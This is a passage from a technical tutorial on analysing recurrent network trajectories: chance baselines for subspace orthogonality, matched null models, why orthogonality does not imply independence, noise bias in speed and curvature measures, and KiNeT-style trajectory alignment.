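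$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos\theta| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{2100\,\pi}} \approx 0.017$$

This corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. For random subspaces of $p$ and $q$ dimensions, the squared cosines of the principal angles add up to the sum of all $pq$ squared entries of $V_I^{\top}V_R$. Each entry averages $1/N$, so the expected sum is $pq/N$. With the 12 input dimensions of the digit network, this gives:

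| Recurrent dimensions kept | Expected sum of squared cosines | Average share of an input direction inside the recurrent subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.05% |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 48% |

Two random 12-dimensional subspaces would thus share about 0.6% of their squared length. Chance alone can explain a measured angle of 88 or 89 degrees between two directions in such a network, without any effect of training or function.

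Studies of language models have checked the same arithmetic in larger spaces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates an average squared cosine of 4/5,120 for random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space and confirms it by simulation. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees between random subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions.

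In Goudar and Buonomano's control, an untrained network, the recurrent and input deviations were orthogonal, as the baseline predicts for random recurrent weights. If the trained network's subspaces were also orthogonal, that might not be a result of training.

### Building a matched null

The $pq/N$ baseline assumes that activity could point anywhere among the $N$ units. Real activity is more confined. Rajan and colleagues measured its effective dimension with

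$$N_{\text{eff}} = \Big(\sum_a \tilde\lambda_a^2\Big)^{-1}$$

where $\tilde\lambda_a$ is the share of the variance along the $a$-th principal component. If $n$ components share the variance equally, the formula gives $n$. In their chaotic networks it came to only about 2% of the number of units, even with strong connections.

For a network of 2,100 units, 2% is 42 dimensions. If the activity filled only those 42 dimensions, and filled them evenly, two random 12-dimensional subspaces within them would have a mean squared cosine of 12/42, or 0.29, compared with 0.006 in the full space. Suppose a researcher measures 0.05. The conclusion then depends on the baseline. The measured value is almost nine times the value expected in the full space, which suggests that the subspaces are aligned, but less than a fifth of the value expected within the 42 dimensions, which suggests that something keeps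 them apart.

Elsayed and colleagues solved this problem by drawing their random subspaces from the space that the recorded activity occupied. Their procedure adapts to a simulated network as follows:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix $C$ of the network's whole state across all trials and times.
2. Draw random vectors from a normal distribution with covariance $C$, so that directions with more variance come up more often.
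3. Turn these vectors into two sets of perpendicular directions, with as many dimensions as the measured input and recurrent subspaces.
4. Calculate the chosen measure of overlap for this random pair.
5. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the random overlap is as small as the measured one.

With 10,000 such draws, Elsayed and colleagues found that the preparatory and movement subspaces in both monkeys were closer to orthogonal than expected by chance, which is a much stronger result than a small index alone. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) uses the same method to test its alignment index against 1,000 random ten-dimensional sets of directions.

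A null can also help identify the cause of low overlap. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, the alignment index was far below the random value in both recordings and a simulated network. The overlap rose when all the simulated units participated equally in the two epochs, so the separation in that model depended partly on how strongly each unit participated in each epoch.

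For the digit network, the covariance null would test whether the subspaces are more orthogonal than expected from the activity space they share. Measuring what training contributed requires a separate comparison with untrained networks that have the same input weights, tested on the same recordings with the same number of dimensions. This comparison needs several untrained networks because time steps from one network are not independent samples.

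### From orthogonality to independence

Suppose the trained network did pass such a test. It still would not follow that the two kinds of integration are independent. A network of two units is enough to show this. External input $u$ drives unit 1, and unit 1 drives unit 2 through a connection of strength $w$:

$$\tau\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + u(t), \qquad \tau\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + w\tanh(x_1)$$

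Both units start at zero. The input component is $(x_1, 0)$, because no external input reaches unit 2. The recurrent component is $(0, x_2)$, because no unit sends signals to unit 1. The subspaces are perpendicular axes, so the principal angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the interaction term and the alignment index are zero.

With $w = 1$ and a constant input of 1, unit 1 settles at 1 and unit 2 at tanh(1), or about 0.76. If the input's sign is reversed, unit 2 settles at −0.76, and with no input, unit 2 stays at zero. The input therefore determines the sign and size of the recurrent component, even though the two subspaces are perfectly orthogonal by every measure.

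Conversely, the recurrent component can be independent of the input without being orthogonal to it. Suppose the input drives unit 1 as before, but unit 2 excites itself with strength 1.5 and unit 1 with strength 1, and unit 1 has no connection to unit 2. After a small initial push, unit 2 keeps itself active at about 1.29. Whatever the input, the recurrent component settles at (0.86, 1.29), which is at 56 degrees to the input axis.

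The angle fails as a test because it reflects the direction of the recurrent output, while whether that output depends on the input is determined by the activity that produces it. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* separates the two in a connection matrix $\mathbf{m}\mathbf{n}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{m}$ sets the direction of the recurrent output and $\mathbf{n}$ selects the activity that produces it. In the first two-unit network, $\mathbf{m}$ is $(0, w)$, $\mathbf{n}$ is $(1, 0)$ and the input arrives along $(1, 0)$. The input is parallel to $\mathbf{n}$, so it drives the recurrent output even though it is orthogonal to $\mathbf{m}$.

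A large random network behaves much like this feed-forward pair. Goudar and Buonomano drew their initial recurrent weights with a gain of 1.6, so the squared weights into each unit sum to about $1.6^2$. Near zero activity, where tanh has a slope of 1, an input component of length 1 therefore produces recurrent signals with a length of about 1.6. The connections scatter the input's effects across the network, so on average only 12/2,100 of the signals' squared length falls back into the input subspace, and the signals are nearly orthogonal to the input.

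Goudar and Buonomano conclude that the dynamics in the input subspace directly shape the timescales of the recurrent trajectories. This could not happen if the recurrent component were independent of the input.

Elsayed and colleagues found the same pattern in neural recordings and call it "orthogonal but linked". A linear decoder predicted the neural state during the reach from the state at the end of preparation, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other, even though the two states lay in orthogonal subspaces. Prediction alone does not prove that one state caused the other, and the task had only eight reach directions. But in Elsayed and colleagues' simple model, preparatory activity did feed into the movement subspace, and the alignment index was only 0.04.

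### Why the noise result appears to conflict

The cancellation that Goudar and Buonomano found in the spectral-noise experiment required a negative interaction term. If the input and recurrent subspaces include every state their components visit, they also include the differences between those states, so exact orthogonality would make the interaction term zero. Exact orthogonality and cancellation therefore cannot both hold for the same network and the same recordings.

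Approximate orthogonality can coexist with complete cancellation, as two invented trials show:

| | Input component | Recurrent component | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | (1, 0) | (0, 10) | (1, 10) |
| Trial B | (2, 0) | (−1, 10) | (1, 10) |
| Difference, B − A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The input and recurrent components are exactly orthogonal in trial A and within 6 degrees of orthogonal in trial B. Yet the difference between trials in the input component points exactly opposite to the difference in the recurrent component, and the two trials' states coincide. Most of the recurrent component is common to both trials, and this shared part gives no information about how the network treats the difference between them.

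The two findings also come from different experiments. The noise analysis compared recordings of equal duration, while the orthogonality claim concerns digits played at several speeds. The claim may describe the overall orientation of the components, while the cancellation may occur in a small part of the activity that varies between recordings. Without the unpublished measurement, nobody can tell whether this resolves the conflict.

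### Small components with large effects

Research on network outputs shows how much can happen outside the leading dimensions. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, measure the cosine $\rho$ between the state and the output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, so that the output is

$$z(t) = \rho(t)\,\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}(t)\|$$

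The task fixes the output, and stable dynamics require activity of a certain size. Large output weights therefore require a small $\rho$, which Schuessler and colleagues call the oblique regime, and small output weights require a large $\rho$, which they call the aligned regime.

They trained one aligned and one oblique network to produce clockwise or anticlockwise rotations. In the aligned network, the first two principal components reconstructed the output almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. In the oblique network, the $R^2$ was 0.005, and the trajectories for the two opposite rotations turned the same way in those two components. Reconstructing the oblique network's output well took eight components, although five explained 90% of the variance. Keeping only those five would have discarded activity the network needed for its task.

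The later journal version of *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* also tests what the recurrent connections do along the output direction. In oblique networks, the leading components are almost orthogonal to this direction, but training still creates negative feedback that suppresses noise along it. The angle between the leading components and the output direction does not reveal this feedback. A sudden push along the output direction disturbs the output strongly at first but has little lasting effect, while a push along the leading components shifts the rhythm permanently.

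The journal version also calculates $\rho$ for recordings from monkeys. $\rho$ was 0.04 to 0.07 when the animals turned a hand pedal and 0.17 to 0.23 when they controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface. Random output weights typically give a chance value of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the multi-output form of the measure, which *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* also uses. This is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.02 for 2,100, so values from populations of different sizes are not directly comparable.

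### What orthogonality can support

If the input and recurrent subspaces are exactly orthogonal, there is no negative interaction term, so the recurrent signals cannot bring two trajectories closer together than the input component alone would put them. This makes Goudar and Buonomano's claim testable, because if it is true, the states at matching points in a fast and a slow version of a digit should be at least as far apart as their input components. Their training favored bringing these states closer together, because its targets for different speeds were stretched or compressed copies of one trajectory, and matching them would again require cancelling the input differences.

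Orthogonality also lets a researcher separate two kinds of activity by projection, as Elsayed and colleagues did with preparatory and movement activity. This is useful for neural recordings, where the exact split is unavailable, but adds little in a simulation that already provides both components.

Independence needs a measure of influence. In a simulated network, the immediate effect of a small change in the input component on the recurrent signals is

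$$W^R D\, V_I$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each unit's tanh at its current activity. If this matrix is zero throughout a trial, small changes in the input component do not alter the recurrent signals. In the first two-unit network with $w = 1$, it is $(0, 0.42)$ when unit 1 has an activity of 1, which exposes the dependence that every angle missed.

A researcher without the weights can estimate something similar from activity and measured inputs. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits the rule $V(t+\delta t) = A\,V(t) + B\,s(t)$, where $V$ is the network's state and $s$ is its input. It then compares networks by their controllability matrices, which contain $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on, and so track where an input goes at later steps. For the two-unit network near zero activity, with $w = 1$ and a step of 0.04 time constants,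 $B$ is $(0.04, 0)$ and $AB$ is $(0.0384, 0.0016)$, where the second entry of $AB$ is the input reaching unit 2. Because the fitted rule is linear, it may miss effects that appear only when large inputs push the units into the curved parts of their tanh functions.

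## Measuring speed, path length and curvature

Goudar and Buonomano used the orthogonality claim to help explain how their network handles the same digit at different speeds. The speed result depends on measuring how fast the state moves and how sharply its path bends. Both measurements are hard to interpret because the measured bend changes with the sampling interval, noise lengthens the measured path, and two leaky units with no connections between them reproduce the general pattern found in the trained network.

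### Speed, path length and bend

Linear speed is the length of the velocity vector, $v = \|\dot{\mathbf{x}}\|$. In a simulation without noise, the network equation gives it exactly. For recorded states, dividing the distance between consecutive states by the sampling interval gives an estimate of the speed, and summing these distances gives the path length.

For the bend, let $\mathbf{T}$ be an arrow of length 1 pointing along the path. Curvature is the rate at which this arrow changes with distance travelled, $\kappa = \|d\mathbf{T}/ds\|$, and the radius of curvature is $\rho = 1/\kappa$. In any number of dimensions,

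$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\|\dot{\mathbf{x}}\|^2\|\ddot{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 - (\dot{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\ddot{\mathbf{x}})^2}}{\|\dot{\mathbf{x}}\|^3}$$

In a simulation, we can also compute the acceleration by differentiating the network equation, which gives $\tau\ddot{\mathbf{x}} = -\dot{\mathbf{x}} + W^R D\,\dot{\mathbf{x}} + W^I\dot{\mathbf{y}}$, where $D$ again contains the slope of each unit's tanh.

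Researchers who have only sampled states usually measure the turning angle between one step and the next. With $\Delta_t = \mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1}$,

$$\theta_t = \arccos\left(\frac{\Delta_t\cdot\Delta_{t+1}}{\|\Delta_t\|\,\|\Delta_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) averaged this angle over a video clip and over a monkey's neural responses to it, and called the average global curvature (*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*). *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) applies the same measure to artificial vision models. It also distinguishes the turning angle from the angle between two successive states. The latter depends on where the origin lies and can be tiny even when the path bends sharply.

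The turning angle is not strictly a curvature, because it depends on how far apart the samples are. Menger curvature, which *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) applies to language models, corrects for the spacing. It is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle through three successive states:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{2\sin\theta_t}{\|\mathbf{x}_{t+1}-\mathbf{x}_{t-1}\|}$$

The invented three-unit network from the start, whose trajectory was an arch, shows the difference. Here are its measurements with all five states, and again with every second state left out:

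| Sampling interval | Path length | Turning angle at 200 ms | Radius of the circle through three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.42 | 39° | 0.45 |
| 200 ms | 1.39 | 71° | 0.60 |

The path length hardly changes, while the turning angle almost doubles. The radius also changes, because three widely spaced points approximate the top of the arch poorly. With denser samples, the radius would converge to a fixed value, but the turning angle would shrink towards zero.

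The turning angle depends on speed as well as curvature, so it can mislead when trials differ in speed. With a fixed sampling interval $\Delta t$, it is roughly the angular speed $v/\rho$ multiplied by $\Delta t$, where $v$ is the speed and $\rho$ is the radius of curvature. If a slow trial retraces a fast trial's path at half the speed, each of its turning angles is about half as large. A researcher who treated the angle as curvature would wrongly conclude that the slow path was straighter.

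### Three ways to double a duration

Suppose a trajectory follows a circular arc of radius $\rho$ and turns through a total angle $\Phi$. Its path length is $\rho\Phi$, so its duration is

$$T = \frac{\rho\,\Phi}{v}$$

The duration can double in several ways, given here as multiples of the original values:

| Change | Linear speed | Radius | Path length | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
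| Radius only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both equally | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The angular speed halves in every row. Goudar and Buonomano call the first row "constant distance" and the second "constant speed". The last row, with a factor of √2 in each quantity, lies midway between them. The slow trial can stay on the original path only in the first row.

The table also shows that path length always equals mean speed multiplied by duration, so it adds no information once those two are known. Path length reflects the radius only if the trajectory turns through the same total angle at every speed. A straight path can double in length without bending, and a path that gains wiggles gets longer while its radii get smaller.

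### The warped-digit experiment

Goudar and Buonomano took one recording of each of the ten digits by a single speaker and stretched or compressed the recording's 12 frequency channels in time. A warp factor of 2 means the digit lasts twice as long. They trained a 2,100-unit network at warp factors of 0.7, 1 and 1.4 (30 inputs) and tested it at factors from 0.5 to 2. This fourfold range approximates the natural variation in the speed of speech.

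The network had to write each digit in the same handwriting and at the same pace, regardless of how fast the digit was spoken. It began writing 300 milliseconds after the sound ended, using three output units to control the pen's position and its contact with the paper. One of the two control networks kept its random recurrent weights, and the other was trained only on the activity that followed the sound. The output weights of all three networks were trained in the same way.

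The first test measured how far each warped trajectory strayed from the reference trajectory, which the network produced for the unwarped digit. Goudar and Buonomano measured the distance from each state in the warped trial to the nearest state on the reference trajectory, then averaged these distances over the sound. The fully trained network stayed much closer to the reference than either control did, including at warp factors outside its training range. The nearest points could in principle come in the wrong order, so they also calculated a matrix of distances between every moment of the warped trial and every moment of the reference trial. If the warped trial retraces the reference, the zero distances in this matrix form a diagonal whose slope depends on the warp factor. The fully trained network came closest to this pattern.

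An image classifier scored the handwriting. The fully trained network did far better than the controls at speeds outside the training range. Between the trained speeds, the network that had learned only the later activity also wrote very well, although its trajectories during the sound were further from the reference. Staying close to the reference path therefore helped outside the training range but was not necessary within it.

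The second test concerned speed. If the network simply retraced one path, its mean linear speed would be inversely proportional to the warp factor. In runs without noise and from a common initial state, neither the trained nor the untrained network followed this rule. Goudar and Buonomano then measured the mean speed and total path length of the recurrent component and compared them with the two extremes. Both networks fell in between, with slower digits producing slower and longer trajectories. Training made the speed depend more strongly on the warp factor, which moved the network towards constant distance. PCA plots of a 100-millisecond stretch of one digit showed separate arcs, with wider arcs for slower versions. (Whether such arcs are parallel requires a different test.)

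Goudar and Buonomano conclude that slower digits produce larger radii of curvature, but they did not calculate curvature. They used path length as a "heuristic measure" of the average radius, because a circle's circumference is proportional to its radius. Path length is mean speed times duration, so their graphs of speed and path length present the same measurement twice. If the normalised speed at a warp factor of 2 were 0.7, the normalised path length would be 1.4, whatever the path's shape. The separate evidence about curvature comes from the PCA plots. They could have tested curvature directly by applying the curvature formula to the noise-free states.

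The training targets also affect how to interpret the intermediate result. For each digit, they were stretched or compressed copies of one trajectory, so a network that matched them perfectly would have exactly constant distance in its overall state. One reviewer asked whether the midpoint was special and whether the scaled targets had influenced it. Goudar and Buonomano replied that the network seems to reach the best trade-off between two things that training affects: how far apart the trajectories for one digit are when the sound ends, and how large a deviation the handwriting activity can recover from. This doesn't explain why an untrained network also falls between the extremes. A simpler reading is that the intermediate pattern was there from the start and training removed part of it. A network trained by another rule, without scaled targets, behaved similarly, so the targets are not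 needed to produce the pattern.

### A 25% change in firing range

Goudar and Buonomano predicted that if slower stimuli produce wider arcs, recordings from animals should show each neuron's firing rate varying over a larger range when the stimulus is slow. The reviewers objected that the range in the simulations grew by only about 25% across the whole span of warp factors. They also wanted evidence that the effect was necessary, or at least common, in networks that handle warped input.

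Goudar and Buonomano replied that a change in speed accounts for part of the slowing, so the radius should grow by less than the warp factor. They added that experimenters routinely detect changes of this size, for example in studies of attention.

Both points are fair, but the effect would be small if the firing range tracked the radius exactly. The slowest digit lasts four times as long as the fastest, so the radius would grow by a factor of 1.25 and the speed would fall by a factor of 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, the radius would then account for only 16% of the slowing, far less than half. However, firing rates may understate the change in radius because tanh flattens out. When a unit's activity swings between −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, the range of its firing rate grows by only 27%. A 25% increase in firing range could therefore accompany a much larger increase in radius.

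### Two leaky units without any training

Goudar and Buonomano attribute the pattern in untrained networks partly to leaky integration. A case small enough to solve by hand shows how much this can explain. Take two units with no recurrent connections, and give one the input $\cos\omega t$ and the other $\sin\omega t$:

$$\tau\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + \cos\omega t, \qquad \tau\dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + \sin\omega t$$

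The input goes round a circle of radius 1 at angular frequency $\omega$. Once the initial transient has faded, the state follows a circle too, with a slight lag, and its radius and speed are

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}}, \qquad v = \omega\rho$$

A fast input reverses before the units have caught up with it, so the circle is small. Suppose that $\omega\tau = 1$ at the original speed. Warping the input then gives:

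| Warp factor | ωτ | Radius | Radius relative to warp 1 | Speed relative to warp 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.447 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.894 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Slowing the input by a factor of 2 increases the radius by 1.26 and cuts the speed to 0.63. The trajectory is slower and longer, as in the digit network, although these units have no recurrent signals and have learned nothing. The position between the extremes depends on $\omega\tau$. If the input changes slowly compared with the time constant, the units keep up with it, the radius stays near 1 and the distance is constant. If it changes very fast, the radius is nearly proportional to $1/\omega$ and the speed is constant. (The original paper illustrates the effect with $\int\cos\omega t\,dt = \sin(\omega t)/\omega$. That is an integrator without a leak, so on its own it would predict constant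 speed.)

For the same pair, the radius grows by 25% as the warp factor increases from 0.5 to 2 if $\omega\tau$ is about 0.39 at the original speed. With the digit network's time constant of 25 milliseconds, this corresponds to an input that fluctuates about 2.5 times a second.

Measuring the recurrent component does not remove the problem. Recurrent signals that follow the input component pass through the leak a second time. In a linear chain of two such stages, the final radius is $1/(1+\omega^2\tau^2)$. Slowing from $\omega\tau = 1$ to 0.5 then increases the radius by a factor of 1.6 and reduces the speed only to 0.8 of its original value, which is closer to constant speed than a single stage gets. Signals passing through an untrained network would therefore also be expected to produce an intermediate result in the recurrent component.

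A researcher can attribute temporal scaling to learned recurrent connections only if the scaling exceeds that in the input component and in matched untrained networks. In the digit experiment, speed depended more strongly on the warp factor after training, which is evidence of learning in a way that the intermediate position alone is not. Trajectories also stayed close to the reference at warp factors outside the training range, which is further evidence because the network had no targets there.

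Filtering can change a network's speed only if the pace of its input changes, and a tonic input has no pace. The networks that Hardy and colleagues trained change speed under tonic input, so they are a clearer example of recurrent control over speed.

### What noise does to speed, length and angle

Suppose a researcher records the state of $N$ units, and each recorded value contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A step is the difference between two noisy states, so on average its squared length is

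$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\Delta}_t\|^2 = \|\Delta_t\|^2 + 2N\sigma^2$$

The added term does not depend on how far the state actually moved, so it inflates short steps proportionally more than long ones. A slow trial sampled at the same interval has shorter steps and more of them.

Take 100 units with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so that $2N\sigma^2 = 2$. Let the true path be a straight line of length 100, which a fast trial covers in 100 steps and a slow trial in 200. The measured values are approximately:

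| | Fast trial, true | Fast trial, measured | Slow trial, true | Slow trial, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | 1 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Path length | 100 | 173 | 100 | 300 |
| Turning angle | 0° | 90° | 0° | 109° |

The slow trial's true speed is half the fast trial's, and both trials cover the same distance. Because of noise, the slow trial's measured speed is 0.87 times the fast trial's and its measured path is 1.73 times as long, so exactly constant distance looks close to constant speed.

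The turning angles in the table come from the same calculation. Two successive steps share their middle state, and its noise enters one step with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. This subtracts $N\sigma^2$ from their dot product, so for steps of equal true length $s$ the measured cosine is roughly

$$\cos\hat\theta \approx \frac{s^2\cos\theta - N\sigma^2}{s^2 + 2N\sigma^2}$$

When noise dominates, this cosine approaches −1/2, an angle of 120°. In a high-dimensional space, three points of pure noise are almost equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle, and a path around it turns through about 120° at each corner. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that independent random directions lie about 90° apart, but three vectors of similar length that sum to zero lie about 120° apart.

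The choice of baseline can change how a turning angle is interpreted. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures how a token's representation moves through a language model's layers. It compares the turning angles with the 90° expected of random vectors and treats angles above 100° as strong reorientations. That baseline suits independent steps. In a recording with independent noise on every state, an average angle of 115° may contain no information about the path.

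Noise inside the network behaves differently because the leak carries most of it over from one moment to the next, so the noise limit also depends on the sampling interval. For unconnected units with a time constant of 25 milliseconds, the angle between successive steps made only of this noise is about 91° when samples are 1 millisecond apart and about 119° when they are 100 milliseconds apart.

### Removing the bias

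The simplest remedy in a simulation is to switch off the noise, as Goudar and Buonomano did when they measured speed and path length, though they left it on for the warped trials in the distance test. Averaging over $K$ repeated trials reduces the added term to $2N\sigma^2/K$ but does not remove it.

Cross-validation removes it. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, split repeated trials into two independent sets, A and B, and multiplied the velocity estimated from one set by the velocity from the other. Without the weighting for noise that they also apply, the estimate is

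$$\hat{v}^2 = \frac{\Delta_A\cdot\Delta_B}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

The noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B, so its contribution is zero on average. The result estimates squared speed, so halving the speed quarters the value. Single estimates can be negative. The same method can estimate the dot product used to calculate the turning angle from two sets of trials, but the angle itself keeps some bias because it depends on a ratio of estimates.

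Yin and colleagues also show that a time-averaged speed can hide a pause in neural activity. Two people with paralysis used electrodes implanted in the motor cortex to move a cursor, in short movements of about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds or long ones of about 2 seconds. The squared neural speed peaked early in the long movements, within about 20 milliseconds of its peak in the short ones. It then fell by about 93%, and the activity stayed nearly still while the cursor kept moving. Averaged over the trial, the speed would be lower in long movements, as temporal scaling predicts, even though the activity had changed at much the same pace as in short movements and then paused.

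Turning angles are unreliable during such a pause, because a step of almost zero length has no stable direction. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) leaves out a pair of steps if either is shorter than $10^{-6}$. A noisy recording would need a much higher cut-off, since noise alone produces steps of length $\sqrt{2N\sigma^2}$.

Matched sampling, which takes the same number of states from every trial, helps only partly. With 100 steps in each trial of the invented example, both paths measure 173, so the false difference disappears. But if the slow path really were twice as long, the measured ratio would be 1.41, not the true 2. Matched sampling also makes turning angles comparable between trials that follow the same path at different speeds.

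Differences in the number of steps can reverse a conclusion about path shape. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied the paths of language models' internal states as the models worked through programming, mathematics and logic problems. They measured directness, which is the straight-line distance between a path's ends divided by its length. Harder problems appeared to produce less direct paths, but they also produced longer answers, and longer paths are less direct regardless of difficulty. Once they removed the part of directness that answer length predicted, harder problems went with more direct paths in all three subjects. This correction suits their data better than a timing experiment, where the researcher varies the duration on purpose and regressing it out would remove the effect of interest along with the artefact.

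Curvature needs its own correction. Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore (2025), in *Curvature of high-dimensional data*, argue that in high dimensions a simple estimate may have almost no chance of falling near the true value. They estimate the noise in the data, then find the true curvature that would make the observed estimates most likely. They tested the method on spheres of up to 12 dimensions. Their exact formula applies only to surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space around them, so it does not cover a one-dimensional path through the activity of 2,100 units. The same idea can still be applied by simulating paths of known curvature, adding noise like that in the recording, and checking which of them reproduces the measured value.

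Hénaff and colleagues did something similar with neural recordings. With the amount of data they had, estimating the response to each video frame and computing angles from those estimates gave badly biased results, so they inferred the curvature from a distribution of plausible trajectories. They also simulated a population that matched the recorded one but kept the curvature of the video, and reported the difference in curvature between the two. Across 127 sets of recordings from monkeys watching natural clips, the median difference was −9.9°, meaning the neural trajectories were straighter than the videos. An uncorrected bias could have hidden a difference this small.

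### Principal components and firing rates

Projecting a trajectory onto a few principal components can lower its speed and path length but never raise them, because projection cannot lengthen a step. It can raise or lower the turning angle. In the three-unit example, projecting onto the first component flattens the arch into a straight line, even though that component holds most of the variance. The path length drops from 1.42 to 1.13 and the turning angle at the top drops from 39° to zero. For one video, Hénaff and colleagues measured a curvature of 83° in the full space of the frames and 34° in the first two components. The neural curvature was 19° in both, so the two-dimensional plot showed the straightening but greatly understated it.

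If the principal components capture more of the movement in fast trials than in slow ones, they also distort comparisons of speed. It is therefore safer to calculate speed, length and curvature from all the units and use PCA only for the plots.

Firing rates distort the measurements in another way. Because of the tanh function, each rate changes at

$$\dot{r}_i = (1 - r_i^2)\,\dot{x}_i$$

so a strongly active unit contributes little to the speed of the rates. Triple the input to the two leaky units and slow it from $\omega\tau = 1$ to 0.5 as before. The radius of the activity still grows by 26%, from 2.12 to 2.68, but the highest firing rate rises by only 2%, from 0.972 to 0.991. The path through the rates therefore barely gets longer, and the same pair of trials that lies between the extremes when measured by activity looks close to constant distance when measured by firing rate.

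## Aligning trajectories and testing whether they are parallel

Goudar and Buonomano found trajectories for slow and fast versions of a digit that appear to run side by side in PCA plots. They call such trajectories parallel, and Hardy and colleagues use the same word for their own network. But researchers have tested for at least three different properties under that name: a constant distance between two trajectories, a consistent order among several, and a direction of separation shared across speeds. A set of trajectories can have one without the others. Some separation is unavoidable when the same network runs at different speeds, so separation alone is weak evidence that the network has learned a code for speed.

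### Distance matrices and nearest points

Two trials of different lengths have no obvious pairing of moments. Hardy and colleagues found one with the same kind of distance matrix that Goudar and Buonomano used for warped digits, here comparing a slow trial with a trial four times as fast:

1. Calculate the matrix from the activities of all 1,800 units, with slow time along one side and fast time along the other.
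2. For each moment of the slow trial, find the nearest fast state, and note its distance and its time.
3. Plot both against slow time.

A small example shows what to look for. Suppose a reference trial follows a half-circle of radius 1 in 3 seconds. A fast trial follows an identical half-circle in 2 seconds, displaced by 0.4 at right angles to the plane of the first. Some of the distances are:

| Reference time | Fast, 0 s | Fast, 0.5 s | Fast, 1 s | Fast, 1.5 s | Fast, 2 s |
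|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | **0.40** | 0.86 | 1.47 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| 1.5 s | 1.47 | 0.86 | **0.40** | 0.86 | 1.47 |
| 3 s | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.47 | 0.86 | **0.40** |

The nearest distance is always 0.40. The nearest times are 0, 1 and 2 seconds, so they rise with a slope of 2/3, the ratio of the two durations.

In the network that Hardy and colleagues trained, the distance from each state in the slow trial to the nearest state in the fast trial stayed fairly constant and never reached zero. The time of the nearest fast state rose with a slope of 0.25 against time in the slow trial, as expected from a fourfold difference in speed. For example, the state 4 seconds into the slow trial was closest to the state 1 second into the fast trial. They had trained the network on two copies of one trajectory, so two neighbouring paths are unsurprising. The trials at untrained intermediate speeds are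 more informative, because they also kept a steady distance and a linear relation between matched times.

On two concentric arcs, nearest points lie at the same angle, so the slope compares angular speeds, not linear speeds. A trial that lasts twice as long gives the same slope whether the extra time comes from doubling the radius or halving the linear speed.

The slope can also mislead when two paths head in different directions. Suppose two trials leave the same point at the same speed, along straight lines 60° apart. The point on the second line nearest to any point on the first is only half as far from the start, so the slope is 0.5 and the second trial looks twice as fast. Exchanging the two trials reveals the error, because the slope is still 0.5, whereas a real twofold difference in speed would change it to 2.

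Comparing the directions of the velocities at matched states is a more direct check:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{\dot{\mathbf{x}}_a\cdot\dot{\mathbf{x}}_b}{\|\dot{\mathbf{x}}_a\|\,\|\dot{\mathbf{x}}_b\|}$$

The angle $\phi$ is 60° for the diverging lines and zero throughout for the two half-circles.

### KiNeT and the order of several trajectories

A constant distance between two trajectories does not show how a third would fit in. Remington, Narain and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Sensorimotor Computations through Rapid Reconfiguration of Cortical Dynamics*, introduced kinematic analysis of neural trajectories (KiNeT) to compare several at once. They recorded 324 units in the frontal cortex of two monkeys. Each animal saw two flashes 0.5 to 1 second apart, then had to move its eyes after an equal interval or, in a second context, after an interval 1.5 times as long. Within each context, the analysis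 runs as follows:

1. Sort the trials into five groups by the interval the animal produced, and average each unit's activity within each group. This gives five trajectories.
2. Keep the first ten principal components, which captured 89% of the variance.
3. Take the middle trajectory as the reference. For each reference state $\mathbf{s}_{\text{ref}}[j]$, find the time at which each other trajectory $\Omega_i$ comes closest to it: $t_i[j] = \arg\min_t \|\Omega_i(t)-\mathbf{s}_{\text{ref}}[j]\|$.
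4. Plot these times against the reference times. A slope above 1 means the trajectory is slower than the reference, and a slope below 1 means it is faster.
5. Measure each trajectory's distance from the reference at the matched states. Give the distance a minus sign for the shortest interval and a plus sign for the longest. Each trajectory in between takes the sign of whichever of these two lies in the more similar direction from the reference.
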